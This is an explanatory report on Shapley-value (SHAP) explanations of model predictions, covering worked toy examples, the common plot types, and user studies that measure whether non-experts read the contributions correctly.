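# Whether non-experts understand Shapley-value explanations, and how user studies measure it

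## What a Shapley explanation shows

A Shapley-value explanation splits one output of a machine-learning model into parts, one for each input. Suppose a bank's model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 8 percent and one applicant's at 12 percent. The explanation divides the four extra percentage points among that applicant's income, debts, years in the job and so on. Some shares are positive and some negative, and together they add up to four. Lloyd Shapley proposed the arithmetic in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the machine-learning version its usual form and its name, SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. SHAP is also the name of the free software that most people now use to compute and plot these explanations.

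Engineers use SHAP to look for faults in their own models. Banks, hospitals and public offices also show the results to non-experts, meaning people without training in machine learning. A nurse or a loan officer is a non-expert, though they may know far more than the engineers about patients or loans. To find out whether non-experts understand the explanations, researchers set comprehension questions, ask people to predict what the model will do with a new case, and use questionnaires to measure how well people feel they have understood. Researchers need to know the right answers to use these methods, and with Shapley explanations the right answer is often not the first one that comes to mind.

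### From a prediction to its contributions

Here, a model is a rule, usually worked out by a computer from past cases, that turns a description of a case into a number, called the prediction. Each item in the description, such as income, age or number of rooms, is a feature. The baseline is the model's average prediction over some collection of cases; SHAP's introductory page uses the model's training data. Lundberg and Lee describe the baseline as the prediction one would make without knowing any of the features. A contribution is the amount that one feature adds to or subtracts from the baseline in one prediction. Because the calculation concerns a single prediction, researchers call it a local explanation, as opposed to an account of how the model behaves in general.

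Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use a toy model small enough to check by hand. It predicts the risk of a disease, in points, from two features, fever and cough. A patient with both symptoms gets 80 points, and everyone else gets 0. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the baseline, which is the average prediction, is a quarter of 80, or 20.

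Now take a patient who has both symptoms. The prediction stands 60 points above the baseline, and the explanation has to divide those 60 points between fever and cough. Imagine learning about the patient one fact at a time. Before any facts, the best guess is 20. On learning of the fever, the guess rises to 40, because half of all feverish patients also cough and so have a risk of 80, while the other half have a risk of 0. On learning of the cough as well, it rises to 80. In this order fever has brought 20 points and cough 40. But the facts could just as well have arrived the other way round, and then cough would have brought 20 and fever 40. Shapley's solution is to average over the orders. Each symptom gets half of (40 − 20) + (80 − 40), which is 30, and 20 + 30 + 30 gives back the prediction of 80. (When Lundberg and colleagues asked people online to divide the 60 points as they saw fit,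 an even split was the commonest answer.)

The same procedure works for any number of features. Write $N$ for the set of all features, $M$ for how many there are, and $v(S)$ for the average prediction when one knows only the features in the group $S$. The contribution of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket holds the change in the average prediction when $i$ joins a group of features whose values are already known. The sum runs over every group that $i$ could join. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$. The features before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways, those after it in $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways, and all the features in $M!$ ways. Fever can join only two groups, the empty one and the one that contains cough, and each has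 weight one half, as in the calculation above.

The same calculation can be done for a second patient, who has a fever but no cough and a predicted risk of 0. Learning of the fever first raises the guess from 20 to 40, and learning that there is no cough then lowers it to 0. In the other order, the missing cough lowers the guess from 20 to 0, and the fever changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, fever contributes (20 + 0)/2 = +10 and cough contributes (−40 − 20)/2 = −30, which add up to the prediction, 20 + 10 − 30 = 0. People tend to be surprised that the largest contribution comes from a symptom the patient does not have. They also tend to be surprised that fever contributes 10 points for this patient and 30 for the first, although both have the same fever and the model has not changed.

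Lundberg and Lee note that contributions take a simpler form in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the features are independent, each one's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For example, a model of house prices might add 20,000 for every room. If the average house has four rooms, a house with six gets +40,000 for its rooms and a house with three gets −20,000. A house with four gets zero, even though the model still depends on rooms. Contributions measure departures from the average, so a reader who takes zero to mean that the model ignores rooms has misread the chart.

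Every added feature doubles the number of groups, so the full sum becomes unmanageable when there are many features. Twenty features make more than a million groups. For models built from decision trees, the software uses a shortcut found by Lundberg and colleagues that gives exact results in a fraction of a second. For other models, it estimates the contributions from a sample of cases. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, object that such estimates come without any indication of their error, so the chart may put two bars of nearly equal length in the wrong order.

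### Properties that a reader relies on

The most important property for a reader is additivity, meaning that the baseline plus all the contributions equals the prediction. Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and game theorists call it efficiency. It lets a reader treat the contributions as a full account of the difference between the baseline and the prediction.

Two more properties make the individual contributions meaningful. A feature that never changes the prediction, whichever other features are known, gets a contribution of zero, as the patient's eye colour would if the toy model received it but didn't use it. Two features that always change the prediction by the same amount get equal contributions, as fever and cough did for the patient who had both.

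Lundberg and Lee add a requirement that they call consistency. If someone changes a model so that a feature makes a bigger difference than before, the feature's contribution must not shrink. An older method for decision trees, which Lundberg and colleagues call Saabas after its inventor, violates this requirement. It uses only one order, the order in which the tree tests the features. In the toy model the tree tests for fever first, so for the patient with both symptoms the method gives fever 20 points and cough 40. Lundberg and colleagues then change the model so that a cough adds 10 points of risk in every case. Cough now matters more, so the new tree tests for it first, and the Saabas method cuts its share from 40 points to 25. The Shapley calculation raises cough's share from 30 points to 35.

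Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum, only the Shapley value is additive, is consistent, and assigns zero to features missing from the case. This theorem is the main reason the method is well regarded. It concerns how to divide a prediction among features and does not establish whether people can understand the result.

### When a feature is unknown

The theorem also doesn't specify how to calculate the formula's $v(S)$, the average prediction when some features are unknown. Ordinary models cannot run with missing inputs, so someone has to choose how to handle them. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) surveys the choices. Some methods retrain the model for every group of features. Others keep the model and average over plausible values for the missing features, but define plausible differently. Each method satisfies the theorem for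 its own definition of $v(S)$, but the resulting contributions differ.

Merrick and Taly show how far apart the results can lie. They imagine a removal firm whose model scores job applicants from 0 to 1 on two features, whether the applicant is male and whether the applicant is good at lifting. The model pays no attention to lifting and gives every man a 1 and every woman a 0. In the firm's data 90 percent of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are among them. For a man who lifts well the prediction is 1, and these are the explanations:

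| How the calculation fills in the unknown feature | Baseline | Contribution of "male" | Contribution of "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With values from applicants who match on the known feature | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| With values from all applicants | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 |
| With every possible value equally often | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1. In the top row, lifting gets half the credit even though the model never uses it, because every good lifter in this data is a man, so knowing that an applicant lifts well reveals his sex. Merrick and Taly regard this as a defect, and it plainly is one for somebody checking the model for sex discrimination. It is easier to defend if the question is what an observer could infer about the score from each fact, since an observer who learns that the applicant lifts well can infer a score of 1.

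Lundberg and Lee define SHAP as in the top row. In practice they often simplify the calculation by treating the features as independent, which gives the second row. The rule that a useless feature gets zero holds in both of the lower rows and can fail only in the top one. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a model that uses one feature and ignores another that is computed from the first. The ignored feature can get a share under the top row's definition, but it gets zero under a lower row's. All the versions agree in the fever example because the symptoms there are independent and equally common. Real features, such as income and education, rarely meet these conditions, and the finished chart doesn't show which version produced it.

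### Three drawings of one prediction

Non-experts usually see Shapley values in a plot rather than a table. The three common plots are the bar chart, the waterfall plot and the force plot. The examples below show all three for the patient with a fever and no cough. Each letter stands for one point, R for red and B for blue.

```
BAR CHART (scale: contribution)
             -30                           0         +10
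Cough = no   BBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBB|
Fever = yes                                |RRRRRRRRRR

WATERFALL PLOT (scale: risk)
             0                   20        30
Cough = no   BBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBB   ends at prediction, 0
Fever = yes                      RRRRRRRRRR   starts at baseline, 20

FORCE PLOT (scale: risk)
             -10       0                   20        30
             RRRRRRRRRRBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBB
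             fever=yes cough=no
                       ^ prediction        ^ baseline
```

In these charts, red always marks a contribution that raises the prediction, and blue marks one that lowers it. Red can therefore mark something good, such as a factor that raises a person's predicted income. Confusingly, SHAP's summary plot, another popular chart, uses the same two colours for high and low values of the feature itself.

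In the bar chart, all bars start from zero, so their lengths are easy to compare. The chart omits the baseline and the prediction, so a reader cannot check the sum without finding those two numbers elsewhere. SHAP's *bar plot* page explains that the same command draws a local chart when the user supplies one case and a global chart when the user supplies many, so the name can refer to either. The global chart averages the size of each feature's contribution across all the cases, ignoring its sign. It shows which features most affect the model's predictions overall, but it can look much like an explanation of one person's result.

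A waterfall plot reads from the bottom up. The lowest bar starts at the baseline, each bar above it starts where the one below ended, and the top bar ends at the prediction. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, describe the stack as a running total. The bars are ordered by size with the largest at the top, so a reader who starts there sees the most important feature first but follows the sum backwards. A bar's position along the scale depends only on the bars beneath it and carries no information about its own feature. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot* page, the software shows at most ten rows by default and merges the smallest contributions into a single row.

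*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) describes the force plot as showing "the same information as waterfall plots, but as a single bar". Red sections on the left push right, blue sections on the right push left, and they meet at the prediction. The baseline is marked separately on the scale. To get from the baseline to the prediction, a reader has to subtract the total length of blue from the total length of red. In the drawing above, this gives 10 − 30 = −20, the change from the baseline of 20 to the prediction of 0. The outer ends of the bar have no meaning, and here the left end falls at −10, an impossible risk. With dozens of features, the smaller sections become very thin, and SHAP doesn't label sections below a certain size.

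All of these plots can be hard to read because of their units. The toy model's points are easy to grasp, but many models that sort cases into two classes produce log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something is true to the probability that it is false. Zero on this scale means 50 percent. SHAP uses log-odds by default for classifiers made with XGBoost, a widely used program for building tree models. Lin and Fukuyama show a waterfall plot for a person whose predicted log-odds of earning more than $50,000 a year are −6.75. That is a probability of about 0.1 percent, which few people would guess from the chart. Bars of the same length also don't always represent the same change in probability. A contribution of +1 raises a probability of 50 percent to about 73 percent, but it raises a probability of 1 percent to a little under 3 percent.

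### What a reader can and cannot read off

Test designers need to separate questions that the displayed explanation can answer, or within-scope questions, from out-of-scope questions, for which the correct response is "cannot tell". From a plot of one prediction, with the baseline marked, a reader can tell:

- how the features rank for this case, by the size of their contributions regardless of colour;
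- whether each feature's contribution raised or lowered this prediction relative to the baseline (which is not the same as knowing what a higher value of the feature would do);
- how the contributions add up, from the baseline to the prediction, in whatever unit the plot uses.

A reader cannot tell:

- What would happen if a feature changed. For the patient with both symptoms fever contributes 30 points, but take the fever away and the predicted risk falls by 80. The SHAP manual has a real case of this. One person's capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the model's estimate of their chance of a high income, which might suggest that a smaller gain would be better still, or a larger one worse. The waterfall plot cannot settle it. A second chart, drawn from many people, shows that having no gain at all counts against a person less than having a small one.
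- What causes what in the world. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated a company's customers, so that they knew the true causes of every subscription renewal. Their model gave customers who had reported many bugs a positive contribution for it. Reporting bugs had no effect on renewal, and running into them made renewal less likely; keen customers simply used the product more and complained more. A manager who took the contribution for a cause would conclude that the product needed more bugs.
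- How the model treats other cases. The same fever was worth 30 points to one patient and 10 to another, and nothing in the first patient's plot would have given the second figure.

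## What it means to understand a Shapley explanation

Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "understanding" an explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto, lists the lack of a clear account of understanding among the field's open problems. A person might understand the contributions a Shapley explanation displays, the limits of what those contributions show, the model's behaviour, or the calculation behind the numbers. Someone can understand any one of these well and the rest badly.

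### Four things to understand

The toy model's patient has a fever and a cough, each of which contributes 30 points. A person who can read the chart knows that both symptoms raised this prediction above the average, and by equal amounts. A person who knows the chart's limits sees that it doesn't show what would happen if the fever went away. Someone who knows the model can tell that the risk would fall to 0. Someone who understands the calculation could explain why the same fever counts for less in a patient without a cough.

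These four kinds of understanding need different tests, and all of them differ from satisfaction, trust and good decisions:

| What a study might measure | Example, for this patient | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the displayed contributions | Which symptom raised the risk more? (Neither) | Within-scope questions, with the chart in view |
| Understanding of their limits | Going by the chart alone, how far would the risk fall without the fever? (Cannot tell) | Out-of-scope questions |
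| Understanding of the model's behaviour | What will the model predict for someone with only a cough? (0) | Forward simulation, or questions about changed inputs |
| Understanding of the calculation | Why does fever get 30 points here and 10 elsewhere? | A small problem to work through, or an explanation in the person's own words |
| Satisfaction | Is the explanation clear and detailed enough? | Rating scales |
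| Trust | Would you rely on this prediction? | Rating scales, or how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong |
| Better decisions | Does this patient have the disease? | Share of correct decisions with and without the explanation |

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) sorts the behavioural measures in 32 earlier studies by whether they concern the right answer to the task, the model's prediction, or the model's errors. It has no separate category for reading an explanation, and it treats asking which feature had the most influence as a test of whether people understand the model. That question can test understanding of the model if people have to answer from what they have learned about it, but if a chart explaining the prediction is on the screen, they only have to find the longest bar. *Predictability and Comprehensibility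 in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of SHAP and a rival method, LIME, avoids this problem by measuring separately whether people understand the explanation and whether they can predict what the model will do.

In *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis on interfaces for non-experts, Bove (2023) divides intelligibility into objective understanding and subjective satisfaction. Objective understanding, which this report calls tested understanding, is measured with questions that have right answers. Perceived understanding, people's own sense of having understood, falls under satisfaction because their answers about it cannot be marked wrong.

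Trust is a poor measure of understanding because someone who understands an explanation may find reasons to withhold trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* reports that better comprehension of charts of biased models was associated with lower trust, as one would hope when a model is biased.

An explanation can also make people more confident without making their decisions more accurate. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, who saw one of eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation. No version reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly increased confidence. People might even benefit from a chart they don't understand. One participant in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of experts' views on explanations under European data-protection law, thought customers could use a SHAP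 plot to contest a decision without understanding the plot, because they would know where to inquire further.

### Three readers

A loan applicant can read every bar correctly and still wrongly conclude that increasing a feature with a positive contribution must raise the score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with a single feature $x$. The score is $2-(x-1)^2$, and $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average score is 0. A person with $x=1$ scores 2 and sees a contribution of +2. But 2 is the highest score the model can give, so either raising or lowering $x$ would reduce it.

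The sign of a feature's contribution can depend on other people's values for that feature. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), the score is $x_1-x_2^2$ and a person has $x_2=4$. If values of $x_2$ in the population range evenly from 2 to 5, the average of $x_2^2$ is 13, and the person's contribution from $x_2$ is 13 − 16 = −3. If they range evenly from 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the contribution is +12. In both populations, a small increase in $x_2$ lowers the person's score at a rate of 8 points per unit. An applicant who reads the contributions correctly, but thinks a positive one means that increasing $x_2$ would raise the score, would still get full marks on a test that asked only questions the explanation can answer.

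A nurse may predict the model's output well without looking at the explanation, because the nurse knows which patients tend to be ill and the model has learned much the same from past cases. The nurse does know something about the model's behaviour, but this isn't evidence that the explanation works. Chen and colleagues call such background knowledge task-specific intuition. They prove that, without assumptions about this intuition, explanations may improve people's understanding of what the model predicts but cannot improve their understanding of the right answer or of the model's errors. In their experiments, people were more likely to agree with the model when the explanation fitted their intuitions. A forward-simulation study therefore needs a comparison group that sees no explanation, and cases in which the model's predictions differ from common sense. The toy model's patient with only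 a fever is a good example, since most people would expect some risk and the model predicts none.

A clerk may use a Shapley plot well without ever having heard of game theory, and a strict test might fail them even though they are doing nothing wrong. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, from enabledness, which is knowing how to do something. Either can be shallow or deep. The paper gives the example of native English speakers, who may use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly by intuition, while learners need someone to explain the difference. The clerk is like the native speaker, so asking them to define the Shapley value would test the wrong kind of understanding.

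But Buschmeier and colleagues also hold that complex actions usually require some comprehension. The clerk doesn't need to know the formula or its weights, but does need to know that each bar measures a departure from a baseline and that its length depends on the patient's other features. Otherwise the clerk will eventually make the loan applicant's mistake. An engineer choosing between versions of SHAP needs to know much more about the calculation.

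### Dividing sixty points of risk

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues wanted to show that people find Shapley's division of credit the most natural. They recruited 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, without selecting them for knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw the decision tree of the fever-and-cough model and were told that a person's risk rose from 20 to 80 once both symptoms were known. They then divided the 60 points between the symptoms however they liked. The most common answer was 30 and 30, which is also the Shapley split. A smaller group gave more to fever, which the tree tests first, and an even smaller group gave more to cough, as the older Saabas method does.

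Participants in the survey, who could see the whole model as a small tree, tended to divide the credit as the Shapley rule does. This does not show that people can read a SHAP plot, because the participants never saw one. Someone reading a plot usually sees the contributions but not the model.

The result is weak evidence even about the rule, because a person who halves 60 also arrives at 30 and 30. The survey covered only the original tree. The paper's changed tree, in which a cough always adds 10 points, would have distinguished following the rule from halving the total, because SHAP divides the rise unevenly there.

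A follow-up in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) asked 33 Mechanical Turk workers to divide a "sickness score" for three patients under each of four simple trees, and added headache as a symptom that none of the trees used. SHAP matched the participants' consensus in all twelve cases, while Saabas differed from it in several. But dividing the score equally among the symptoms that affected it would have given the same answers as SHAP every time. In four cases the patient had only a headache and the score was zero, in another four only a cough affected the score, and in the last four fever and cough contributed equally.

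An explanation that agrees with people's intuition isn't necessarily useful to them. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) measured agreement and usefulness separately. When people assigned contributions themselves, their answers agreed with SHAP's for most alerts, though the threshold for agreement was lenient (a weighted rank correlation above 0.20). But showing people the SHAP values had no clear effect on how well they processed the alerts.

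### Whether contributions answer people's questions

A person might read the contributions correctly and still not learn what they wanted to know. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is the normal situation, and they advise against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where the meaning is clear. Their argument about readers rests on these premises:

1. *People want explanations for three reasons.* Kumar and colleagues take the list from Selbst and Barocas (2018). People may feel that they are owed a reason as a matter of dignity, they may want to know how to get a different result, or they may want to judge whether the model's rules are justifiable.
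2. *Someone who asks why has a contrast in mind.* According to Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences, people ask why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP supplies a contrast, the average prediction, but perhaps not one that anybody expected. In the toy model every patient scores 0 or 80, so nobody has the baseline score of 20.
3. *People select among causes, while the Shapley value averages over all orders.* Suppose that a beetle grows long wings only at a certain temperature, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. The Shapley value divides the credit among all three.
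4. *A contribution is not a guide to action.* The person with $x=1$ and a contribution of +2 has nothing to gain from changing $x$.
5. *Contributions do not settle whether a model is acceptable.* Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others (2020) in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP and still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use. Questions about faulty data or unfair bias need tests of their own.

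The mathematical half of the paper argues that choosing a better version of the Shapley value would not solve this problem. If the calculation fills in unknown features from cases that match the known ones, the result depends on which columns count as features. For example, recording the toy patient's cough twice, in two identical columns, raises fever's contribution from 30 to 33.3 and gives the cough columns 13.3 each, or 26.7 together, even though the patient and the predictions are the same. If the calculation ignores the links between features, it runs the model on combinations that could never occur, and the model's output for these may be meaningless. Slack and others (2020) exploited this weakness to build models that discriminate on real cases but look fair in the explanation.

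Both versions also give every feature the same contribution, whatever its value, when a model multiplies independent features that average zero. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each input gets 0.5. Yet adding 1 to the larger input would raise the prediction by 0.1, while adding 1 to the smaller would raise it by 10. The even split is a defensible way to divide credit, since knowing only one input leaves the expected prediction at zero, but it doesn't help someone decide which input to change.

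The premise about action is the most convincing, because it rests on a counterexample that anyone can check and doesn't depend on psychological evidence. The beetle example is a weaker objection than it looks, because the Shapley value still ranks the cause that people prefer first. When a beetle with both mutations is compared with one that has neither and lives at another temperature, temperature gets two thirds of the credit and each mutation gets one sixth. The evidence on judging models comes from data scientists, so it shows that training doesn't prevent misuse, but not how a nurse or a borrower would interpret the same charts.

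### Stating the comparison

Merrick and Taly had already proposed supplying the missing contrast by having the person asking choose the comparison deliberately, an idea Kumar and colleagues discuss. A student who wants to know why an essay got a B+ should see it compared with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays. Merrick and Taly also prove that, for versions of the Shapley value that ignore the links between known and unknown features, the contributions against a group are the average of the contributions against each of its members. The contributions therefore summarise many comparisons with individual cases, and the baseline need not be a score that nobody has.

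Their main illustration is a high-income borrower whose loan application fails because the model puts the risk of default at 0.28. The explanation changes with the comparison:

| | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Address | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | +0.03 |
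| Credit score | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | +0.02 |

(Because of rounding, each column adds up to 0.27.) The borrower's debt ratio, credit score and income seem to have played no part when the borrower is compared with all applicants, but they account for almost a third of the difference when the comparison is with people who got loans. The right-hand column is the better answer for a rejected borrower who asks "why me and not them?"

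Merrick and Taly also warn that averages can hide a feature's importance. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day contributes an average of only 3 rentals to a prediction of 210, yet it is the largest contribution in more than 60 percent of the comparisons with single cases. Large positive and negative values cancel out, so a reader who sees only the average would think that the hour hardly matters.

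Stating what a case is compared with answers much of the objection about contrasts. It also removes one of the toy model's oddities. When the patient who has only a fever is compared with a person who has neither symptom, every contribution is zero, including the missing cough's, which was −30. The 2019 survey in which SHAP matched people's answers also used a healthy population as its comparison.

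The objection about action still applies, because a feature's contribution can differ from the effect of changing that feature. If we compare the patient who has both symptoms with the healthy person, fever and cough get 40 points each, but curing the fever alone would remove all 80. Kumar and colleagues point out that the effect of changing one feature to its value in the comparison case is only one of the quantities averaged to calculate its contribution. The calculation also still mixes one person's values with another's, and some of the mixtures may be impossible. But their argument does not show that people cannot understand a contribution as an answer to the narrower question of how this case differs from a named group.

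That answer depends on the reader knowing what the group is. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list "Compared to what?" among the choices that researchers should report with any such explanation, and they argue that disputes over which of two explanations is correct are usually ill-posed until those choices are explicit. One of the eight versions tested by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues restricted the comparison to cases with model scores in a chosen range, and reviewers tended to call it confusing. But the interface they describe shows a score, a bar chart and short phrases such as "Age value of 70 is high", and doesn't mention a comparison group. The result is a reason not to change the comparison without telling users, but it doesn't show how well people would do if they were told what it was.

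Test questions also need to state the comparison group so that researchers can mark the answers fairly. The answer to "Did this borrower's income raise the predicted risk?" is "no" when the borrower is compared with all applicants, but "yes, by two percentage points" when compared with accepted applicants.

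## Tests of whether people can read the contributions

The most direct test of whether people can read a Shapley plot is to show them one and ask questions that have right answers. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, which reports two experiments with 546 people, who answered questions about house prices from bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots. Most participants could pick out the features that mattered most. They scored much lower on the direction of contributions and on adding contributions together, partly because some of those questions were flawed.

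### Writing the questions

Suppose a plot starts from an average price of $200,000 and shows +40,000 for the number of rooms, −25,000 for the crime rate and −5,000 for the tax rate, so the model predicts $210,000. In a ranking question, the reader identifies the feature that contributed most. In a sign question, the reader says whether the crime rate raised or lowered this price relative to the average. In an additivity question, the reader combines contributions, for instance by adding those for rooms and crime to get +15,000.

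The explanation contains the answers to all three questions. It doesn't show whether the price would fall if crime went up, so a tester who asks that has to offer "cannot tell" as an answer and should score the question separately. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports an online study of 316 people that followed this rule. It measured how well participants understood what an explanation contained and, separately, how well they recognised conclusions that the explanation couldn't support.

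The format of the answers matters too. Most tests use multiple choice, which is quick to mark, but *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) warns that it can overstate understanding, because people can guess, or can recognise an answer that they could not have produced themselves. The chance of guessing right also varies a good deal from one format to another. Collaris and colleagues asked nine questions about each plot. The last column below gives the success rate of someone who picks at random, or who tosses a coin for each tick box:

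| Question | Category | Answer format | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which feature contributed most? | Basic | One of four | 25% |
| 2. Which feature is among the three most (or least) important? | Basic | One of four | 25% |
| 3. Which features have a positive (or negative) impact? | Sign | Four tick boxes, two right | 6% |
| 4. Which feature is, say, the second most important negative contributor? | Sign | One of four | 25% |
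| 5. Which features would increase the price if the model did not consider them? | Sign | Four tick boxes | 6% |
| 6. What happens to the price if feature X increases? | Sign | One of four, including "You cannot tell" | 25% |
| 7. What is the combined effect of features X and Y? | Additivity | One of four price ranges | 25% |
| 8. Which minimal set of features would put the price above a given sum? | Additivity | Twelve tick boxes | Under 0.1% |
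| 9. Which combination would put the price above a given sum? | Additivity | Four tick boxes | 6% or more |

Participants who guessed would average 25 percent on the basic questions, about 16 percent on the sign questions and about 10 percent on the additivity questions, so equal scores in two categories would not mean equal understanding.

Most of these studies recruit people online for a small fee, so researchers include attention checks, which anyone who reads them will get right, and drop the people who fail. Collaris and colleagues dropped 17 of 284 people from their first experiment and 21 of 300 from their second. Such checks catch people who don't read the questions, but a participant who hands the questions to a chatbot may well pass. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found signs of AI help in under 10 percent of survey responses on Prolific, the recruitment site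 Collaris and colleagues used, and in over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a test by Prolific's own staff in which the site's checker caught all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had. Because the chatbots completed their surveys entirely, the test is weak evidence that the checker would catch a person who asks for help with one hard question.

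If each person sees more than one plot, the order can affect the result because people get used to the questions or grow tired. The usual remedy is to counterbalance, showing half the participants the plots in one order and the rest the opposite order. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compared how well 25 people could read contribution plots from two kinds of model. After a warm-up, everyone answered questions about the new kind first, and the paper warns that the order and the difficulty of the data may have influenced the comparison.

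Repeated answers also raise a statistical problem. In the house-price experiments, each person gave up to 18 answers, nine for each of two plots. Someone who is good with charts will tend to do well on most questions, so 18 answers from one person carry less information than one answer each from 18 people. Collaris and colleagues used a multilevel model, which estimates each participant's ability separately from the effects of the plot and the type of question.

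### House prices in three plots

The predictions came from a model trained on census data about Boston-area housing in the 1970s, with 12 features such as the crime rate, the number of rooms and the tax rate. Participants needed good English, unimpaired sight and at least a bachelor's degree. They read a description of the features, then saw a plot for one house and answered the nine questions in random order. They then saw a different kind of plot for a second house and answered the questions again. The researchers assigned the pairs of plots at random and varied which plot and which house came first. They expected the waterfall and force plots to do better than the bar chart, because both show how the contributions add up to the prediction.

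They report the results of the first experiment, with 267 participants, as coefficients on the log-odds scale. A log-odds value $x$ converts to a probability as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The starting point, 1.94, is the log-odds that a typical participant answers a basic question correctly with a bar chart. To get the other cases, one adds the coefficient for the type of question, the coefficient for the plot, and a third for the combination of the two:

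| | Basic | Sign | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 1.94, or 87% | 1.94 − 2.18 = −0.24, or 44% | 1.94 − 1.98 = −0.04, or 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 1.94 + 0.09 = 2.03, or 88% | 1.94 + 0.09 − 2.18 + 0.03 = −0.12, or 47% | 1.94 + 0.09 − 1.98 + 0.21 = 0.26, or 56% |
| Force plot | 1.94 − 0.74 = 1.20, or 77% | 1.94 − 0.74 − 2.18 + 0.74 = −0.24, or 44% | 1.94 − 0.74 − 1.98 + 0.37 = −0.41, or 40% |

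"Typical" here means a participant of average ability, midway between the first plot and the second. Ability varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.93 on the log-odds scale in the model. With a bar chart, someone one standard deviation below average would get about 73 percent of the basic questions and 24 percent of the sign questions right. Someone one standard deviation above average would get 95 and 67 percent.

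Guessing doesn't explain why the basic questions were so much easier. A common correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides the result by 100 percent minus the guessing rate. This changes the bar chart's scores from 87, 44 and 49 percent to roughly 83, 34 and 43 percent, which slightly widens the gap.

The clearest difference between the plots was on the basic questions, where participants scored about ten percentage points lower with the force plot. Their scores were lower by a similar amount on the additivity questions, although the force plot is meant to show additivity. Across all nine questions, the researchers estimate that participants scored about six percentage points lower with the force plot than with the bar chart, or roughly half a question. Participants also took longer over the basic questions with a force plot and rated it as less informative. Collaris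 and colleagues note that the force plot was the only one of the three with a horizontal layout, so the layout may explain the results rather than the idea of opposing forces. Crowding may also contribute, since SHAP leaves the smallest sections of a force plot unlabelled and this model had 12 features.

The waterfall plot showed no clear advantage. Its estimate for additivity questions is seven points higher than the bar chart's, in the direction the researchers had predicted. But the published tests don't show whether that gap is real, because they cover only the plot's effect on basic questions and whether its effect on additivity questions differs from that. The researchers had also calculated that they needed about 288 people to detect a medium-sized difference reliably, so they could easily have missed a small one. They tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler, although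 people did not read them better than waterfall plots.

### Learning from the first plot to the second

Collaris and colleagues report that people generally did better on the second plot they saw, and that the force plot's disadvantage disappeared when it came second. But the improvement is less even in their coefficients. With a bar chart, a typical participant's success rate on basic questions rises from about 82 percent when the chart comes first to about 92 percent when it comes second. Bar-chart readers don't improve at all on sign and additivity questions.

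On additivity questions, the force plot matched the bar chart when shown second. Its success rate was about 34 percent when shown first and 46 percent when shown second, compared with 52 and 46 percent for the bar chart. On the basic questions, an estimated gap between the two remained, at roughly 8 points when the plots were shown first and 12 when they were shown second, but the uncertainty is too large to say that it grew. The waterfall plot did slightly better than the bar chart on sign and additivity questions when it was shown second.

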